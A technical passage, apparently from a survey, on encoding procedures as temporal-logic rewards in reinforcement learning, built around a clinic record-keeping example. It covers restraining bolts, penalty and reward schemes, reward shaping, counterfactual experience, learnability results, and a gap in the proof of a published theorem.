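De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, credit their product to the 2018 paper but use a different convention, in which the automaton reads the new state s′. A restraining bolt is a separate module that monitors its own propositions, tracks a formula and gives the agent extra reward. Propositions about what has just happened represent actions. In one experiment, a robot beeps to announce that it is visiting a cell, and one proposition is true when it has just beeped. Both conventions remain in use. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, read the new state, unlike the 2025 paper with the same first author.

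Either convention works if the formula, the detector and the product all follow it. Suppose the detector reports what the agent has just done, as the new-state convention requires, but the programmer copies the old-state product:

| Step | Action | New-state product reads | Old-state product reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check | "checked" | nothing yet |
| 2 | update | "updated" | "checked" |
| 3 | upload | "uploaded" | "updated" |
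| 4 | any | the result of step 4 | "uploaded" |

The patient-record formula allows no idle steps, so the old-state product sends the automaton to its sink at step 1 and the agent never receives a reward, which is at least easy to notice. If the formula did allow idle steps, the automaton would register the upload at step 4, and the learning algorithm would credit the reward to whatever action the agent took at that step. If the episode ended with the upload, the agent would never receive that reward.

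The opposite mistake, writing a condition for the old state when the product evaluates it in the new one, is harder to spot. Suppose the agent should check only when a patient is waiting, and the designer writes the step as `waiting ∧ a`. After a proper check, that patient has left, and another is waiting in the new state with probability 0.3. The probability is the same after a pointless check of an empty room, because a patient may arrive by the next step. Both kinds of check therefore pass the test equally often, and the reward contains no information about whether the agent followed the rule.

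A product that reads only new states also skips the initial state, because it first reads a state after the first action. If a formula constrains the initial state, the designer can have the automaton read that state before the episode begins. The patient-record formula would then need an extra `true` at the front, because the agent has not yet acted in the initial state.

### Paying for every accepted prefix

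The formula determines how often the agent receives the reward r. Brafman and colleagues list `⟨(¬g)*; g⟩end`, which gives the reward only the first time g is true, and `⟨true*; g; true*⟩end`, which gives it at that step and at every later one. A designer might describe both as "reward g", but if g first becomes true at step 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted return over an endless run is 0.81r for the first formula and 8.1r, ten times as much, for the second.

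The patient-record formula has a more serious problem, because it permits uploads with nothing new to upload and so accepts c, cc, ccc and so on. An agent that uploads at every step receives r every time, or 10r in total. One that repeats check, update, upload satisfies the formula only at every third step:

r(0.9² + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁸ + …) = 0.81r / 0.271 ≈ 2.99r

These are the same values that the two agents earned when the designer simply rewarded uploads. Although the formula describes a procedure, it is no better as a reward than the one it was meant to replace.

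Brafman and colleagues offered the formula as a preference "on top of whatever other requirements/rewards exist", but giving the physician other rewards does not necessarily help. Suppose a patient is always waiting and each check earns t. The agent can then earn t at every step by checking or r at every step by uploading. An update earns nothing and makes no later reward possible, so an agent that always takes the larger reward is optimal, and no optimal agent ever does an update.

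The designer therefore needs the stricter version of the procedure, with at least one new update before each upload:

`⟨((a; b); (a; b)*; c)*⟩end`

An agent that begins with an upload now enters the sink and gets nothing from the formula. Repeating check, update, upload is still worth about 2.99r, and no other behaviour earns more from the formula. If checks also earn t each, this routine is worth about 3.69t + 2.99r, while checking at every step is worth 10t, so the designer has to set r above about 2.11t to make the routine worth more.

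The repaired formula still rewards some correct traces more than others. An agent that treats two patients before each upload follows the procedure as well as one that uploads after every patient, but it satisfies the formula only at every fifth step and earns about 1.60r. Brafman and colleagues wanted uploads "occasionally", but rewarding every accepted prefix pushes the agent to upload after every patient.

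### Penalties and the length of an episode

The designer can give the agent a reward of r at every step where the trace satisfies the formula, or a penalty of r at every step where it does not. The two schemes differ by exactly r per step. If all episodes have the same length, the total difference is the same for every policy, so both schemes favour the same behaviour. If the agent can influence the length of the episode, the reward gives it a reason to continue, whereas the penalty gives it a reason to finish early.

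Rewarding an agent for following rules is known to give it an incentive to carry on. A conditional rule such as "if a patient is waiting, check them" also counts as satisfied when nobody is waiting, and Neufeld and colleagues point out that an agent may then try to extend its run to keep collecting rewards for compliance. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore uses formulas that describe violations and attaches penalties to them. The agent receives no reward for merely avoiding violations, so a longer run has no value in itself.

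Their automaton needs a reset because a violation leads to an accepting state that it cannot leave. Without a reset, the agent would be penalized at every later step, however well it behaved. In the 2025 version, Neufeld and colleagues build the reset into the product. After a violation, the automaton returns to its initial state or, for obligations that remain in force, to the state it was in beforehand.

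For the patient record, the designer could penalize each step that would lead to the sink q3, and return the automaton to q0 after each penalty. Attaching the penalty to ¬φ would be a mistake, because it would also penalize the agent for being halfway through the procedure, when it has made a check but not yet the update. If the formula allows idle steps, an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, so the designer needs another reward to encourage it to treat patients.

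### Paying once for the complete trace

When only the finished run should count, Brafman and colleagues define the value of a trace as the undiscounted sum of ri over the formulas that the complete trace satisfies. To obtain this value from the same product, they have the `stop` action make a new proposition `done` true and replace each formula φ with done ∧ φ.

This replacement does not work as printed. A bare proposition in LDLf refers to the first step of the trace, so `done ∧ φ` requires the run to be over at the first step. Moving `done` to the end, as in `⟨true*; done⟩end`, does not help under the 2018 convention, because the agent takes no action in the state where `done` is true and that state never becomes part of the trace. The formula φ also has to allow for the extra step. The trace {a} {b} {c} {stop} does not satisfy the patient-record formula, which has no place for the `stop`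 step. Naming the `stop` action in the formula, as in `⟨((a; b)*; c)*; stop⟩end`, solves all of these problems.

If the automaton reads the new state, `done` can replace `stop` in this formula. De Giacomo and colleagues include such a proposition in the restraining bolt, which lets a formula restrict its reward to the end of an episode.

Giving the agent r only once, when it stops, removes the incentive to upload endlessly but creates an incentive to stop early. The table gives the best run for three path expressions, where R stands for `(a; b); (a; b)*; c` and the discount factor is 0.9.

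| Path expression | Best run | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| `((a; b)*; c)*; stop` | stop at once | r |
| `R*; stop` | stop at once | r |
| `R; R*; stop` | check, update, upload, stop | about 0.73r |

The repair that worked for prefixes is not enough here, because the outer star still allows zero rounds. This did no harm when prefixes were rewarded, since the agent had to take a step before receiving anything. With `stop`, however, the agent can end the run immediately, producing a one-step trace that receives the full reward. Requiring at least one round solves this, but with discounting the agent then treats one patient and stops, however many are waiting. Without discounting, treating one patient yields the same reward as treating twenty. The number of patients has to be accounted for by another reward or in the formula, for instance by allowing `stop` only when nobody is waiting.

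Giving the reward only at the end has an advantage when a single breach ruins the whole run. An agent that follows the procedure for 300 steps and then breaks it loses the entire bonus, whereas it would keep what it had earned so far if each prefix were rewarded. But the agent learns nothing from the reward until it stops, when the reward comes as a "surprise", as Brafman and colleagues wrote in 2017. Reward shaping can help by giving part of the reward in advance.

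In their experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues ended each episode as soon as the formula was satisfied or could no longer be satisfied, or after a maximum number of actions. An agent trained this way also collects the reward only once, but needs no `stop` action. It would upload once and finish with the original patient-record formula, but would have to complete one full round to earn any reward with the repaired formula.

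### How large the bonus must be

Even a correct formula competes with whatever else the agent can earn. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 at step 2, while the full procedure earns the same 10 plus a bonus r at step 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shortcut is worth 0.95 × 10 and the procedure 0.95⁴ × (10 + r). The agent prefers the procedure if

r > 10 × (1/0.95³ − 1) ≈ 1.66

The bonus only has to make up for the three steps of delay. If the agent still receives the 10 every time but earns the bonus only 80% of the time, perhaps because the detector misses some updates, r must exceed 1.66/0.8, or about 2.08. If the procedure fails one time in five and the agent then earns nothing, the threshold rises to about 4.58.

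The result also depends on whether the agent can repeat the task. If it can repeat either behaviour forever, the shortcut earns 10 every two steps and the procedure earns 10 + r every five. The bonus r must then exceed about 17.1, because one run through the procedure takes as long as two and a half shortcuts. A designer who calculates the bonus for one run and then trains the agent on long episodes will set it far too low.

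Above some threshold, a larger bonus no longer changes the best policy. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) proves this for formulas on infinite traces. Under certain assumptions, there is a weight λ* above which the best policy satisfies the formula with the highest achievable probability. In practice, the paper leaves the weight for the user to tune, for example by raising it until the agent satisfies the formula often enough.

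The threshold for r can be very high if the agent rarely loses its bonus after a breach. Suppose the agent gains 1 by skipping a step and loses the bonus only once in a hundred times, because the detector usually misses the omission. Ignoring discounting, r would have to exceed 100 to deter the agent from skipping the step. Improving the detector is then more useful than raising the bonus.

A very large bonus creates its own problem when the agent cannot rule out violations. Neufeld and colleagues warned in 2026 that an agent in a risky environment may abandon its main task to avoid even a slight increase in the risk of breaking a rule with strict priority. In the clinic, if every check carries a small risk that the record system fails before the update, the safest policy is to never check anyone.

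De Giacomo and colleagues require the designer of a restraining bolt to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's other rewards, and they leave choosing the right scale outside their paper. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues replaced trial and error with an algorithm that calculates the penalties. They prove that the resulting optimal policies minimize violations in a given order of priority, but later violations count for less because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations at step 8 weigh slightly less than one at step 1, so an agent may put off a violation even if it then commits two. The algorithm also works only for fairly small sets of states and actions. For larger problems, the 2026 paper searches for penalties by training agents with different values and comparing the results.

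A reward r therefore constrains an optimal agent only if the formula excludes every unwanted way of collecting it and r exceeds anything the agent could gain by breaking the procedure. If r is smaller, it expresses only a preference, and the agent will break the procedure whenever a shortcut is worth more than r. Even if r is large enough, training may not find the optimal policy, and the agent can break the procedure while it is still learning. De Giacomo and colleagues accordingly do not guarantee strict compliance even after training. If a single breach is unacceptable, the designer has to block the forbidden actions.

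## Training the agent when reward depends on the whole procedure

An agent cannot learn from even a well-designed reward until it receives one. In the product MDP, the agent receives the bonus only when the automaton accepts. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it may take a very long time to complete a procedure even once.

Suppose a procedure has five steps, and at each step the agent has four actions, only one of which is right. Any mistake sends the automaton to its sink and ends the episode. An agent acting at random then completes the procedure in about one of every 4^5, or 1,024, episodes. With ten steps, its chance is about one in a million. The difficulty also depends on how strict the formula is. If a wrong action leaves the automaton in the same state, as in a formula that allows interruptions, the random agent needs four attempts per step on average and finishes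 all five steps after about 20 actions.

### Q-learning on the product MDP

Most of the remedies build on Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, q, a), where s is the state of the environment, q the state of the automaton and a an action. Each value estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes a now and acts optimally afterwards. When an action leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) and earns the reward r, the algorithm changes one entry of the table:

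Q(s, q, a) ← Q(s, q, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, q′, a′) − Q(s, q, a)]

The maximum is over all actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate. If the episode ends at this step, the update omits the term with γ. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one.

The agent learns the values of the steps backwards, one step at a time. In the five-step example, suppose all values start at zero and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, breaking ties at random. The first success raises only the value of the fifth step. The fourth step gains value the next time the agent gets the first four steps right, which takes another 256 episodes on average. The agent needs an average of 1,024 + 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 = 1,364 episodes to learn the whole procedure, and three quarters of them are spent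 reaching the first success.

### Paying for progress

Reward shaping, or paying part of the reward in advance, can change what the agent learns, since an agent that earns a bonus for every check may go on checking forever. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and replaces the reward r with

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

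Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, attach the potentials to automaton states and suggest giving higher potentials to states closer to acceptance. In their example, a care robot should make sure that a patient eats lunch before taking medication. The potential is 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication.

Choosing potentials for the patient-record automaton takes more care because its starting state q0 is also its accepting state. The table shows three ways to choose them for the stricter version, which requires a new update before each upload. The reward is 100 per completed upload, and γ = 0.9.

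| State | By distance to acceptance | By steps to the next reward | By value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start, accepting) | 90 | 30 | 299 |
| q1 (update due) | 30 | 60 | 332 |
| q2 (upload possible) | 60 | 90 | 369 |
| q3 (sink) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent then receives the following rewards, including the 100 for the upload:

| Action | By distance to acceptance | By steps to the next reward | By value iteration |
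|---|---|---|---|
| check in q0 | −63 | 24 | 0 |
| update in q1 | 24 | 21 | 0 |
| upload in q2 | 121 | 37 | 0 |
| another check in q2 | −33 | −36 | −70 |
| mistake in q0 | −90 | −30 | −299 |
| mistake in q1 | −30 | −60 | −332 |
| mistake in q2 | −60 | −90 | −369 |

With potentials based on distance to acceptance, the agent loses 63 when it starts a new round. It would lose 90 for a mistake, so the check still looks best. But if the formula allowed idle steps, the agent would lose only 9 by waiting in q0, and an untrained agent would prefer to wait. Basing the potentials on the number of steps to the next reward removes this problem.

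The last column follows a method from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*. They treat the automaton as a small decision process in which the agent can make any propositions true at will, and compute the value v(q) of each state by repeating

v(q) ← max [reward + γ v(next state)]

until nothing changes. Here v(q2) = 100 + 0.9 v(q0), while v(q1) = 0.9 v(q2) and v(q0) = 0.9 v(q1), which gives the numbers in the table. The best actions now earn 0 and all others cost something, so an agent whose values start at zero has to make each mistake only once in each state.

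Toro Icarte and colleagues use −v as the potential. In the clinic, this would give the agent a reward of 299 for a mistake at the first step and nothing for a correct check. They acknowledge a similar effect in their example, where an agent that should deliver coffee without breaking decorations gets 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking one. The best policy stays the same, but v is safer than −v for a procedure with a sink.

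Shaping doesn't change the best policy because it adds the same total, −Φ(q0), to every endless run, with later shaping rewards offsetting earlier ones. With potentials based on steps to the next reward, an agent that checks and then makes a mistake collects 24 − 0.9 × 60 = −30 from shaping. An agent that makes a mistake at once also collects −30, as does one that follows the procedure forever, in addition to its ordinary reward.

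This is not guaranteed if the episode stops early. Suppose time runs out after a check and an update. The agent has collected 24 + 0.9 × 21 = 42.9 from shaping, and no later step cancels it. Camacho and colleagues therefore set the potential after the last step to zero. The shaping reward for the final update is then −60 instead of 21, and the total is −30 again.

One experiment tested shaping on a student who has to pass all courses in an order that respects the prerequisites. The potential rose with each course passed and fell to zero if the student broke the order. With four years of four courses each, all five planner configurations earned the reward in every run with shaping, but none earned it in any of 30 runs without shaping. The planners knew the transition probabilities, so the experiment shows that shaping helps a short-sighted search but doesn't measure how much it helps an agent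 that has to discover the environment.

### Reusing each experience

An ordinary learning agent receives only a number as its reward, although the designer has the automaton that produced it. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learning algorithm the automaton as a reward machine. After each action, the algorithm can then work out what would have happened if the automaton had been in a different state, which they call counterfactual experience.

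Suppose the agent uploads at the very start, in q0, and breaks the procedure. Plain Q-learning records only that an upload in q0 leads to the sink. But the automaton also shows that the same upload would have earned 100 in q2. The algorithm therefore updates the table for every automaton state p, not just the current one:

Q(s, p, a) ← Q(s, p, a) + α [r_p + γ max Q(s′, p′, a′) − Q(s, p, a)]

Here p′ is the state the automaton would have moved to from p, and r_p is the reward it would have given. The environment's transition from s to s′ is the same in every update because the automaton does not affect the environment. A wrong label from the detector is also used in every update.

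In the five-step example, the agent can now discover the reward by taking the fifth action once, whatever the automaton's state, without completing the procedure. If the environment's state makes no difference and the agent acts at random, this takes four actions on average. The fourth step gains value after another four actions, and the agent learns the whole procedure after about 20 actions instead of 1,364 episodes.

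The method requires an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, meaning one that can learn about one way of behaving while the agent behaves in another. At every step, the algorithm makes one learning update per automaton state. That is four for the patient record, but 243 for the program that interleaves the checks and updates of five patients.

### One policy per automaton state

The designer can also give each automaton state its own Q-function. With tables, this is the same as counterfactual experience, because the single table just splits into parts. With neural networks, the designer can use either one large network that receives the automaton state as an input or several small ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues found the two about equally good in one experiment, but the single network needed three layers of 1,024 units, while the small ones each had six layers of 64.

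Separate Q-functions are useful when several tasks share steps. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate Q-function for each formula that can remain after part of a task is done. "Eventually b, then eventually c" and "eventually d, then eventually c" both leave "eventually c" after their first step, so the two tasks share that Q-function. Every action updates all the Q-functions, including those for tasks the agent isn't currently working on.

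A hierarchical version trains a separate policy for each transition of the automaton, such as "get from q1 to q2", and a higher-level policy chooses among them. This often learns quickly, because each policy receives a bonus as soon as its own transition happens. But each policy is trained without regard to what comes next. In the coffee example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

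### Results with reward machines

For *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in four environments, two with discrete states and two with continuous ones.

| Task | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four errands in an office grid | 60 | Counterfactual experience quickly reached the best solution. The hierarchical method started faster but settled for a worse one. |
| Ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid | 6 on each of 10 maps | The ranking was similar, with a much larger lead over plain Q-learning. |
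| Touching coloured moving balls in a given order | 2 on each of 10 maps | Counterfactual experience did best. |
| Simulated running robot, back and forth between two points | 20 | Counterfactual experience completed 9 laps on average and the hierarchical method about 6. |
| The same robot, reaching a distant point | 20 | The hierarchical method needed fewer than 90 steps. Counterfactual experience reached the point in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. |

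In the lap task, the standard algorithm was no better than random even after 30 million steps. The hierarchical method lost time because its agent ran at full speed up to each turning point and overshot.

Counterfactual experience stops helping in the last task because the robot earns its reward only at the distant point, and imagining another automaton state does not move the robot closer to it. In the clinic, the method therefore helps a great deal if the agent can check, update and upload at any moment, but much less if the only upload terminal is in a distant room that an untrained agent rarely enters.

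In the grids, shaping improved Q-learning and counterfactual experience but made the hierarchical method worse. In the task with the moving balls, it made all the methods worse. Shaping that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy therefore doesn't always speed up learning.

### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn from failed runs. Suppose a robot should reach point A but ends up at point B. The algorithm stores the run twice, once as a failure to reach A and once as a success in reaching B. The policy is a neural network that takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching B can help it reach A.

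*Do It for HER* combines this with counterfactual experience. The tasks include driving a car to one point and then another while avoiding an unsafe area. The designer writes the conditions as inequalities over the car's coordinates, and a general-purpose solver determines at each step which are true, so nobody has to program a detector for each task. The goal is a state of the product MDP from which the next step completes the formula. The algorithm copies each run once for every automaton state, then stores each copy a second time, with the product state it ended in as the goal.

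The experiments covered four driving tasks of increasing difficulty, with 20 runs for each method. On the two easier tasks, counterfactual experience alone did about as well as the best method. On the third task, it fell behind the methods that used hindsight. On the hardest task, only the combination of counterfactual experience and hindsight learned a successful policy.

Hindsight relabelling works best when the goals are similar to one another, such as points on a map. "Upload the record" has no similar goals, so an agent learns little when its failed upload is relabelled with a different goal. A run that ends in the sink state also makes a poor training example, because its new goal is a state in which the procedure has already been violated.

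### Learning from logged data

Sometimes the agent cannot practise at all, for instance because mistakes would harm patients, and has to learn from records of past behaviour. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a workshop paper of July 2026, train transformers on stored runs. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next item of a sequence. The automaton contributes to the training loss instead of the reward:

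loss = (1 − w) × prediction error + w × (−log P)

P is the estimated probability that a run generated by the network satisfies the formula. To estimate it, the algorithm samples runs and feeds them to a version of the automaton that takes probabilities as input instead of definite propositions. The loss therefore changes smoothly with the network's parameters, which training requires.

The test environment was a grid with bombs and goals. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, both without the automaton and with the best value of w.

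| Model | Formula | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | never hit a bomb | 0 | 1.00 |
| Decision Transformer | never hit a bomb and reach a goal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trajectory Transformer | never hit a bomb | 0.353 | 0.499 |
| Trajectory Transformer | never hit a bomb and reach a goal | 0.018 | 0.047 |

The perfect scores come from only two or three training runs per setting (the paper gives both numbers), and the table shows results for the best of several values of w. Ansarifard and colleagues do not know why the second model gained so little. Neither formula prescribes an order of steps, so the experiment does not show whether the method can teach a procedure.

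### What theory guarantees

Tabular Q-learning on the product MDP converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every product state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that counterfactual experience preserves this convergence because every invented transition has the correct probability. The result gives no bound on training time, and it no longer holds in general when a neural network replaces the table.

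A stronger guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), limits the number of samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best one, after a number of samples that depends only on δ, ε, the objective and the numbers of states and actions. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) notes that efficient algorithms with this guarantee are already known for discounted rewards. A designer who has chosen an automaton, a reward and a discount factor can therefore rely on the guarantee, at least for small problems.

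But maximizing discounted reward does not always maximize the probability that the agent completes the procedure, which may be what the designer wants. Suppose the agent can upload over a fast line, which works at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise permanently loses the record, or a slow line, which succeeds with probability 0.01 at each step without risk of losing the record. The slow line is certain to work eventually, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth only about 0.09r, against 0.9r for the fast one. Raising γ above about 0.9989 reverses the preference, but an even slower line could still be worth less than the fast one. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem for all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

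Maximizing the probability directly has another limit. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula on infinite traces is PAC-learnable only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. Alur and colleagues independently reached a similar result for "eventually" and "always".

The central example of Yang and colleagues translates easily to the clinic. Suppose there are two servers. At each attempt, one stores the record with probability p, and the other destroys it with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent can try again. Until it has seen a record stored or destroyed, it can only guess which server is which. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

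log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 attempts if p is 0.01 and 16,094 if p is 0.0001. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples they needed rose as p fell.

Finite traces remove some of these difficulties. On an infinite trace, "upload infinitely often" is difficult to handle even with rewards based on long-run averages, but on a finite trace the same formula requires only that the last step be an upload. If every episode also has a fixed maximum length, the automaton accepts or rejects the trace by then, and known fixed-horizon algorithms provide a PAC guarantee.

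The difficulty remains when traces are finite but can be arbitrarily long. Yang and colleagues leave such objectives to future work, but their example still applies. An agent that keeps trying until the record is stored or destroyed almost certainly finishes, but no limit on the number of attempts holds for every p. The designer needs to set a deadline or know something about the environment, such as the smallest probability with which anything in it can happen.

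A deadline can change which behaviour is best. With 100 steps, the slow line succeeds only 63% of the time, so the agent should use the fast one. The slow line is better only when the agent has at least 230 steps.

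## Adding a procedure to an agent that cannot see its terms

The person who writes the procedure may not have helped build the agent. Suppose a clinic buys a finished robot that senses only its location and what it is holding. The clinic's rules concern patients' ages and the contents of their records, which the robot cannot see. Rebuilding its sensors for every new rule would be expensive, and the clinic might not want to share the data.

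De Giacomo and colleagues designed the restraining bolt in 2019 for agents that cannot see a procedure's terms. It is named after the device that restricts a droid's actions in Star Wars. The bolt tracks the procedure with its own detectors and an automaton, and it sends the agent only extra reward and the automaton's current state.

### Two views of the same world

At any moment, the agent's sensors turn the state of the world into a state s, and the bolt's detectors turn it into a set ℓ of true propositions. Neither side knows how s and ℓ are related. Each step then proceeds as follows:

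1. The agent chooses an action a based on its own state s and the automaton state q.
2. The world changes. The agent observes its new state s′ and receives its ordinary reward R(s, a, s′).
3. The bolt reads the new propositions ℓ′ and moves the automaton from q to q′ = δ(q, ℓ′).
4. The bolt sends the agent q′, along with the extra reward if q′ is an accepting state.

As in the product MDP, q may combine the states of several automata, and the agent needs q to tell whether an update or an upload is due. The agent never receives ℓ, but it can infer something about ℓ from q. For example, if the automaton moves to its sink, the agent can learn that its last action broke the rule.

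The bolt needs no model of the agent or the world, so the same bolt can be attached to different agents. It can therefore also specify something that the agent has no means of doing, as De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge. To verify a trained agent formally, someone would have to model how its actions affect the bolt's propositions, and the bolt was meant to make such modeling unnecessary.

### Reducing the problem to ordinary learning

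De Giacomo and colleagues argue in three steps that standard algorithms can solve this problem.

| Step | State of the process | What the agent may use |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 4 | (s, ℓ), with rewards on traces | all past and current values of q and s |
| Lemma 5 | (q, s, ℓ), with ordinary rewards | current q and s |
| Theorem 6 | (q, s), with ordinary rewards | current q and s |

The first step combines the two views into a single process. It also turns the agent's ordinary rewards into formulas, one for each combination of s, a and s′, each true when the trace ends with that transition. The second step builds the product MDP, which lets the agent ignore its history. The formulas for ordinary rewards need no automata here, because the latest transition determines whether they are true.

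The third step removes ℓ. The proof starts from the equation for the value of a state under a policy that chooses action a:

v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [reward + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′)]

The sum is over all possible next states. The reward depends only on s, a, s′ and q′, so it does not involve ℓ. The proof then observes that q′ can be computed from q and ℓ′ without knowing ℓ, and concludes that

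P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

If this equation holds, ℓ drops out and an ordinary MDP over (q, s) remains.

The observation about q′ is correct, but the equation does not follow from it. We don't need ℓ to compute q′ once we know ℓ′, but we may need it to predict ℓ′. The probability on the left is P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a) if q′ = δ(q, ℓ′) and zero otherwise, so it still contains ℓ. The proof therefore assumes that the current hidden propositions do not affect the next step once q and s are known, but the theorem does not state this assumption.

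### A light that the agent cannot see

A small example shows how this assumption can fail. The agent's own state never changes, and at each step it can wait or press a button. A hidden light is on at the start and changes at every step, so it is off after step 1, on after step 2, and so on. The bolt gives a reward of 1 if the light is on after the step in which the agent first presses the button:

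`⟨(¬pressed)*; pressed ∧ on⟩end`

An agent that waits once and then presses always succeeds, which is worth 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. But q and s stay the same until the agent presses, so an agent that always takes the same action for the same q and s either presses at once and fails or waits forever. Choosing at random helps a little. The best probability of pressing is about 0.3 per step, which gives an expected value of about 0.31.

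In an ordinary MDP, a policy that uses the agent's history can do no better than the best policy that uses only the current state. Here, using the history nearly triples the value, so q and s do not form an ordinary MDP. The problem is partially observed, because the right action depends on something the agent cannot see but may be able to infer from its history. The chance that a first press succeeds depends on how long the agent has waited, so there is no fixed transition probability to learn, and the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not apply. The example also contradicts Lemma 5, which states that the agent loses nothing by ignoring its history.

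In the clinic, the light's counterpart could be a server that is sometimes offline. If the bolt can detect that the server is offline but the robot cannot, the robot may be unable to tell when to upload.

The theorem holds if the agent's own state determines all the hidden propositions, or if the automaton records those that affect the next step. A designer can meet the second condition by adding a formula with a reward of zero. For the light, this is the pair (`⟨true*; on⟩end`, 0). Its automaton has two states, which show whether the light was on at the last step, and the bolt sends the current one to the agent along with the states of the other automata. The bolt must also read the initial state before the episode begins, because the automaton would otherwise start as if the light were off. This repair reveals one of the hidden propositions to the agent and can double the number of product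 states.

The other solution is to give the agent a memory, for example a neural network that processes the sequence of past q and s. The 2019 paper's problem definition allows policies with memory, so only the reduction to (q, s) fails.

### What later work says about the assumption

Cipollone's master's thesis, *Symbol Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning agents for non-Markovian rewards* (2020), supervised by De Giacomo, gives a shorter version of the argument. Cipollone argues that an optimal policy needs only q and s because, once these are known, the current reward does not depend on the hidden propositions. Cipollone adds that a formal proof would have to show the same for the value of each state, and refers to the 2019 paper for the complete proof. In the hidden-light example, the claim about rewards is true but the claim about values is false, because the agent's value before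 the first press, if it could see the light, would be 1 when the light is off and 0.9 when it is on.

Cipollone's own example also uses a light, but the agent receives images of the room, so the agent's state determines whether the light is on and the problem does not arise.

The thesis treats partial observation as a separate topic. If a finite automaton can compute every hidden proposition from the agent's observations so far, there is an equivalent MDP whose states are those of a finite machine. The alternating light meets this condition because the automaton only has to track whether the number of steps is odd or even, but a light that changes at random does not. Cipollone suggests that a bolt could help in some partially observed environments, but does not formally connect the two results or return to the proof of Theorem 6.

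*Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, 2024) does not state the assumption either. One of its theorems again removes the hidden propositions from the agent's state, and the proof sketch refers to the proof of Theorem 6. Anyone who uses a bolt should therefore check whether the assumption holds in their own environment.

### Clocks

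The 2024 paper deals with a different limitation of the original design, in which the bolt reads one set of propositions for every step the agent takes. A robot may make thirty small movements between a check and an update, and the first of them would violate the patient-record formula.

Inserting iterations over irrelevant steps, as described earlier, solves this, but the resulting formula is also true of a trace in which the agent does nothing. If the bolt gives a reward for every accepted prefix, the agent can collect rewards forever by standing still.

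A clock avoids both problems. It is a second finite automaton that reads every step and outputs 1 for a tick and 0 otherwise. The procedure's automaton takes a transition and gives reward only when the clock ticks. In the clinic, the clock could tick whenever the robot checks, updates or uploads. The designer can then keep the original path expression, and idle steps neither violate it nor produce reward.

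De Giacomo and colleagues combine the clock and the procedure into a single reward machine. If the clock has m states and the procedure has n, the combined machine has at most m × n states. The clinic's clock needs only one state, because the current propositions determine whether it ticks, so the combined machine still has four states.

They also prove that a clock adds no expressive power. Any LTLf formula with an LTLf clock has an equivalent LTLf formula without one, and the same is true of LDLf. Finding the equivalent formula can be impractical, however, since their translation involves three exponential increases in size for LDLf and four for LTLf. Even a small example becomes harder to read. With a clock that ticks when q is true, "p holds at the next tick after the first" is simply ○p. Without the clock, it becomes

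¬q U (q ∧ ○(¬q U (p ∧ q)))

where q is a proposition, not an automaton state.

### Breakout, Sapientino and the cocktail party

The 2019 paper tested the bolt on a video game and two simulated robots. All the agents learned with n-step Sarsa. Sarsa resembles Q-learning, but it estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including its random actions. The n-step version adds up the rewards of the next n steps before relying on an estimate. The tests used an n of 100, a discount factor of 0.999, and a 0.2 probability of a random action. The bolt also used reward shaping, which the paper does not describe for lack of space.

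In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks and earns a reward for each brick it hits. It observes the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball. The bolt detects which bricks remain and requires the agent to clear the columns from left to right. The agent may hit bricks further to the right, but must not finish a column before those to its left. Two versions of the agent, one that could only move and one that could also fire at the bricks, learned from the same bolt.

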